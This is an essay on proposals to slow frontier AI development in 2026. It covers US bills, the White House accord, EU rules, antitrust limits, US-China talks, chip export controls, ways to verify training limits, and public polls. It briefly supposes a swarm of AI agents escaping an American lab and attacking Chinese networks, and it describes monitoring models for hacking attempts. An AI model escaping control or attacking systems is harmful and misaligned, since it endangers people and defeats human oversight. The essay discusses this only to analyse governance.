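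The leading federal bill has moved closer to the states' position. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

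Trahan began rewriting the bill after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The president could veto even the rewritten bill. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member votes, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks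 some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has only about two dozen members so far.

### The White House accord

Trump has rejected the case for slowing down. After Amodei's September essay, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). His administration has taken some safety steps, all voluntary for the companies. An executive order in June let the government examine frontier models before release if their developers agreed. Amodei wanted that testing to be mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

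On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
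- a committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord goes further than the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 because an outsider is supposed to check the controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no government auditor and no common testing method, so a company can choose both who examines it and how. The accord also does not limit how fast or how far anyone may develop AI. The signatories thought it might make sense to turn its terms into law "over time".

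Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, with the stated purpose of keeping America in the lead. He gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around the start of February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

### Spending on lobbying and elections

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to MIT Technology Review. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million.

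Much larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a new political group called Leading the Future had more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. This warned other legislators that they could become targets too if they sponsored similar bills. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

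These sums are small for the companies involved. $100 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI reportedly sought in September. The industry could therefore spend far more if a law threatened to slow it substantially. But the donors have not gotten everything they wanted. The ban on state laws lost by 98 votes, and voters then elected a Congress more inclined to regulate.

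### Europe keeps its rules for frontier models and delays others

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. For AI practices that the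 act bans, such as social scoring, the maximum fine is 7% of turnover.

The delay affects a different group, the "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. An omnibus law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of most duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

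In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold Europe back in global competition. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. That was a fair reason, since companies can't easily meet unfinished standards. Critics replied that the Commission was rewarding lateness, and that people would go without protection from systems already in use.

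Fear of falling behind affected negotiations even before the act passed. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha. The rules passed anyway, and the omnibus law left them in place. The EU has shown that a large market can bind frontier developers, but most of those developers are American. It is easier to regulate another country's leading companies than one's own, and the EU hasn't yet had to choose between enforcing a rule and keeping a European company in the lead.

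### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined the law he wants the United States to pass. It would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI sets out its five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess its safeguards whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
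3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to, under a system much like bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
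5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

The first three parts would extend what some states or companies already do. The fourth and fifth would be new, because they would slow development even if nothing had gone wrong.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). If each generation of AI takes T months to build the next but must wait w months before starting, a cycle takes T + w months and progress falls to T/(T + w) of its former speed. With a three-month wait, a six-month cycle slows to two-thirds of its speed and a one-month cycle to a quarter, so the rule slows progress most when self-improvement is fastest. No matter how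 fast the AI became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

The wait would slow companies less than this, because they could keep using the previous model in the meantime. It also doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last. And since the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might avoid it by advancing in small enough steps. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

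Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is about coordination, which a treaty could answer. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with those who want a halt about the dangers and benefits of AI.

### Capture, incumbents and competence

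The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that these rules would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. According to the magazine, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and a firm with that much to lose may hesitate to embarrass its client.

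Amodei answers the objection that his law would favor incumbents by saying it would exempt smaller companies. Several existing measures do this by applying only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them. Customers or investors might still expect a small company to meet the larger companies' standard, and a company that grows quickly past the threshold would have to meet all the requirements at once. Still, the pacing rule would restrain the leading companies first, which a cartel of those companies would have little reason to want. The objection is stronger against expensive paperwork than against a limit on capability.

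Anthropic's own lobbying gives critics a better argument. In his essay, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed. But a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Diario TI. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the company's lobbying has aimed at minimal oversight. Anthropic may have changed its mind within a few weeks, or its lobbyists may have settled for what they thought could pass. Either way, legislators should judge the company by the text it supports in Congress.

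Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day Amodei published his principles and announced the training delay. The rise fits the suspicion that investors expect regulation to protect the company, but they may also have thought neither the law nor the delay would cost it much.

Even an honest regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. In aviation, which Amodei cites as an industry where compliance is compulsory, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Licensed auditors and embedded evaluators would give a regulator expertise independent of the developer, provided that the developer neither chooses nor pays them.

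Regulators can also choose the wrong measure, as the United States did when it banned supersonic flight by limiting speed instead of noise. A threshold of 10^26 operations could become a similar mistake if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which avoid this problem but are much harder for regulators to apply, because counting operations is easier than measuring what a model can do.

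### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement. A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

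Good intentions are a weak defence for rules that restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that barred engineers from competing on price. The society thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it couldn't defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement six days earlier by publicly endorsing Amodei's essay, and that this agreement would give subscribers less for their money. The subscribers accept that any company may slow down by itself, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their case looks difficult because publicly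 praising an essay is not a promise to hold back a product. But a pacing agreement with dates and limits would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to begin work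 on shared safety requirements.

These officials are right about much of what companies want to do together. In 2014 the government told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and a similar statement could cover flaws in AI safeguards. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates, which a pacing agreement would have to cover. Rivals who pace each other often need to learn quickly if one cheats, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but antitrust law discourages them from exchanging that kind of information directly. An independent evaluator could check each company without passing its plans to the others.

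Antitrust law also makes legislation more attractive than a private agreement. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a rule that slows all of them, and then comply with it. If Congress doesn't act, a company takes the least legal risk by slowing down alone, but that is also the kind of slowdown most likely to help its rivals.

### Resistance to data centres

Some of the most effective opposition to AI's growth has come from people who object to data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and sometimes water. Neighbours complain about noise and higher power bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had helped to block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. From late March to June 2025 it counted another 20 projects, worth $98 billion. The two totals can't be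 added together reliably, because a long-delayed project could appear in both.

These figures overstate how much computing capacity was lost, since a delayed project may open only a few months late and a blocked one may move. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a $3.6 billion data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use far less water and pursued the project outside the city limits. Another county may also welcome a project that one has refused, because data centres pay property taxes and their construction brings jobs.

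Opponents of data centres have made companies wait for permission before they build, which supporters of AI safety laws have not managed to do. A council can refuse a permit without measuring a model's capabilities or winning a vote in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates in the November elections promised to act on data centres, and that Democrats took full control of six more state governments. But local decisions don't distinguish a centre that trains frontier models from one that stores photographs, and a company short of capacity can give its most advanced training priority over other work. Developers can also satisfy many opponents by paying for their own power and using less water, which would leave the pace of AI development much as it was.

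## Restraint between the United States and China

Opponents of AI regulation often point out that an American law can't slow a Chinese developer. Holding developers in both countries to the same limit would require an agreement between the two governments. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to talk regularly about AI, warn each other of accidents and keep people in charge of major military actions, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

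### What the governments want and what they have agreed

The Trump administration wants above all to keep the US lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Chinese leaders say AI governance should prioritize security, transparency and fair access for developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and Beijing promoted the idea again in 2026. Such a body could give China influence over international standards and would appeal to countries that fear being shut out of AI. But the proposal does not limit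 how capable AI systems may become.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one says "AI" where the American one says "SI". Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

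The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then gave two versions of their agreement. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the second version would let a drone choose a minor target by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

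The understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But like the taboo on nuclear weapons, it covers use but not development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The incident channel could matter more. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

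### Beijing's answer to the calls for pacing

After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. In the remarks published in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he called for open and inclusive development but neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

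He was responding to an essay in which Amodei urged democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as the last of his three steps, and urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

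Beijing's complaint has some force, because a state that is behind has little reason to accept a plan designed to keep it behind. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it got limits on American and British bases in return. Amodei's plan offers China a lower risk of disaster but no comparable concession.

Not every Chinese reader dismissed the idea of a pause. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause, in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together under effective verification. It inferred that both the United States and China would have to take part.

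### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

If the leader in AI will be able to dominate every other state, a government that slows down could lose its independence if its rival only pretends to do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. On this view, only the leader can safely slow down, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

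Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung dispute this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI whoever wins. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack before the Americans finish, and then either gives in or can be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that would give up some of its lead to work on safety. But Bessent described the lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that sees its lead this way will be reluctant to give any of it up.

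Both countries have good reason to fear losing control of AI, and neither gains if the other loses control. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on AI fail. But a country can want its rival to be careful and still want to beat it. Leaders also have to share the fear of losing control. Trump has called the danger a hoax, while Xi took a "more measured tone" in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

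Hardware is a better reason for hope, because so few companies can make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could count new chips at a handful of factories, which they could never do with copies of encryption software. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own chip industry.

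Others doubt that China is racing towards the same goal. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies meant to win such a race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo also argues against treating the contest as zero-sum. China's conduct gives them some support. Its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were pursuing a secret weapon. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI.

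This evidence comes from what China says and does in public, however, and a government racing in secret might behave the same way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's goal was superintelligence. A developer could also reach dangerous capabilities simply by trying to sell better products. Beijing's current aims are therefore less reassuring than they sound, though they do suggest that American negotiators would not have to overcome a fixed Chinese plan for dominance.

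### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023. On its combined benchmark index, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Amodei's estimate in November was similar.

Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But people who compare short answers may not notice which model could complete a week of difficult programming. None of these measures covers models that developers have not released.

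In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, that is, to train weaker models on their answers. Beijing rejects such allegations. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, and Washington could pause for longer without losing its lead. Otherwise, a six-month American pause would use up most of a seven-month lead.

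The gap in hardware is probably wider. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He was defending a policy, but Chinese companies' persistent efforts to buy, rent and smuggle American chips suggest that they think their own aren't good enough.

### Chip controls as a test

Export controls mainly restrain a rival, but they show whether a government can keep a limit in place when companies and diplomats want to relax it.

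In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge because of the new restriction. Three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump, the administration let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. In August the government arranged to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

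The administration had also extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. That November, it suspended the extension for a year as part of a truce in which China delayed new controls on rare earths.

Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told a Senate committee on 2 December that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also argued that democracies owe their lead largely to computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Six days after the testimony, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 chip, with the government taking 25%. An H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20 by the measure used in American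 export rules.

The administration tightened its policy again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. Under a new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one, so companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between them, and the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence.

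Politics played a part in the timing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions global attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Huang had resigned days earlier amid spying allegations involving a Chinese national. The government was also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that announcement as a sign of the split. The law firm adds that the agency used to say its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for wider authority. A court might therefore question whether it has that authority now.

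Licensed Chinese buyers could still buy H200 chips but ordered few, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing had been discouraging companies from relying on American chips since 2025 because it wanted to build a domestic chip industry, so this wasn't restraint in AI either.

Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That inference is fair, and it suggests that chips could be part of a bargain. But the same record makes American promises look unreliable. The administration reversed itself within three months on a limit that hurt China more than the United States, and it would face much more domestic pressure over a limit on American developers. China would therefore have reason to want a firmer commitment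 than an agency's rule.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

The simplest limit counts the operations used to train a model:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American bills and laws described earlier, in 29 days. The 750 chips that a Chinese company may rent without triggering the November rule would take more than ten years. Because the large cluster needs only a month, yearly inspections would find a violation long after the model was finished. An agreement would also have to count the computation used in training after pretraining.

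Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Factories and sellers can record each chip's serial number and buyer. Satellites and electricity companies can reveal large sites, since 100,000 H100 chips and their cooling draw around 140 megawatts. But 750 of them draw only about one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Records also fail when chips are smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

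A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

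Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched it. They could rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the record was genuine. If 5% of a site's chips were doing undeclared work, and their owner couldn't predict which ones inspectors would choose, checking only 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

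Other on-chip measures would prevent violations instead of recording them. A chip could stop working unless its licence was regularly renewed, or it could be limited to exchanging data quickly with a fixed group of other chips, which would make large-scale training impractical. Such features alarm a buyer whose rival controls them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and the company denied installing any. The two countries would probably have to design the hardware together, or attach monitoring devices that both could examine.

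*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Even if each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance if they were truly independent. However, a government that controlled the site, the staff and the local police might defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

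| Task | Available now | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | Sales records and checks on some customers | A shared register that includes Chinese-made chips |
| **Finding data centres** | Satellite images and power records for large sites | A reliable way to find sites of about one megawatt |
| **Locating chips** | Optional software for some Nvidia chips | Protection against tampering, and coverage of older chips |
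| **Checking their work** | Research methods and some security features in chips | A tested system that both rivals trust with their secrets |
| **Inspecting sites** | Experience from arms control | Any agreement to admit inspectors |

The November rule incidentally creates part of this system. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A treaty would need the same records for both American and Chinese developers, but nobody is collecting them.

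A fixed limit would also weaken every year, because developers find ways to train with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 750 in just under five years. To hold capability steady for four years, governments would have to cut a limit of 10^26 operations to about 1.6 × 10^24. Developers can also spread training across distant sites, as the company Prime Intellect did with a small model in 2024, though slow connections make this harder for large models.

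Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic improvements will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Verification of large data centres could therefore support restraint for some years, which is what advocates of pacing want, but probably not a permanent ban.

### Treaties, agencies and joint projects

Most of the leading proposals require this kind of verification. They differ mainly in who would be allowed to go on developing frontier AI.

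| Proposal | What it would do | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty to halt the approach to superintelligence** (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) | A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations and stop dangerous research | It has to police ideas as well as chips |
| **International agency** (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) | Inspectors would audit and test projects above a threshold, as the atomic energy agency inspects nuclear sites | It can report a powerful violator but can't compel it |
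| **Joint project** (*A Narrow Path*, 2024) | Countries would ban superintelligence for 20 years and pool advanced research in one laboratory | Whoever controls the laboratory could dominate everyone else |
| **China's cooperation organisation** (2025) | Members would coordinate rules and share access to AI | It limits nobody's capability |
| **Joint safety research** | Rivals would share ways to control AI | It slows nobody, and better control can make AI more useful |

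A treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, deals most directly with falling training costs because it covers research and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. But its limit on training is about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. States could keep using existing models but would give up almost all further progress, which only governments convinced of the danger would accept.

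An agency with a higher threshold would burden its members less at the start, and they could tighten its rules later. It would still need access to sites that both countries regard as vital to their security, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A joint project would partly avoid this problem because scientists from both countries would work in the same laboratory and see the same results. But the Baruch Plan failed over a similar monopoly, and neither government has shown any interest in giving up its leading companies.

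A bargain between the United States and China would also leave out other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could afford frontier training today, but more could as costs fell. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments might find it easier to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders than to restrict its capabilities, but they acknowledge that more research is needed on whether and how this could be done.

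Researchers in Washington have proposed smaller first steps. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their dialogue to find a way of defining urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. IFP, another think tank, wants them to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and start preparing verification measures. This would commit neither side to a limit, so a government that doubts the danger could agree to it without giving up much. Preparation is also urgent because the missing verification tools could take years to build and test. When Bessent described the dialogue's aims in November, he mentioned testing models and warning of accidents, but not how either country might verify a limit on the other.

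## What the public, experts and forecasters expect

An American president who wanted to accept a limit on AI would start with the support of most of the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and only 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Opinion was similar in 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters in that poll wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

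### When slowing down has a price

People give nothing up by saying that AI is moving too fast, so their answers are more informative when the pollster names a drawback of slowing it down or offers an attractive alternative.

The table compares six polls that did so. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports the Axios Harris figures, and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes the AI Policy Institute's poll. Fox News published its own poll. InfoCom summarises a survey that Public First ran for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Gallup worked on its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned the remaining poll.

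| Poll | Date and sample | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Policy Institute** | September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Restrict how powerful models become, even if US companies risk falling behind China: 67% | Disagree: 14% |
| **Gallup** | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
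| **Axios Harris** | 2025, Americans | Get AI right, even if progress is slower: 77% | Advance quickly, despite mistakes: 23% |
| **Future of Life Institute** | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% | Develop it as quickly as possible: 5% |
| **Fox News** | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks: about 80% | Develop it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
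| **Politico** | 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each country | Pause work on more powerful AI: 45–51% | Continue, for the benefits: 31–40% |

The Fox News poll question included a reason to favor speed, staying ahead of China, but speed won no more support than in the Axios Harris poll, where the question paired speed with the risk of mistakes. However, voters could choose "careful" and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. Support for caution was lowest in the Politico poll, where the cautious option was an actual pause. The question also mentioned the benefits people might miss, so the word "pause" may not explain the whole difference.

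The 64% who wanted proof of safety include people who would never accept superhuman AI. Whether the others would accept it depends largely on what counts as proof. Nobody can yet prove that such a system is controllable, so requiring strict proof would in effect ban it indefinitely.

Few polls directly measure support for unilateral restraint. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down, and 65% wanted US companies to pace development even if China did not agree to do the same. The 18-point gap suggests that a rival's refusal reduces support somewhat, but the 83% also includes people who want regulation without a slowdown. NDTV gives neither the exact wording nor the date. Pollsters could test the effect more cleanly by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and mentioning China to only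 one.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for pacing. Very few wanted to stop AI, and more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. The public's position is therefore close to Amodei's, and fits coordinated restraint much better than a unilateral halt.

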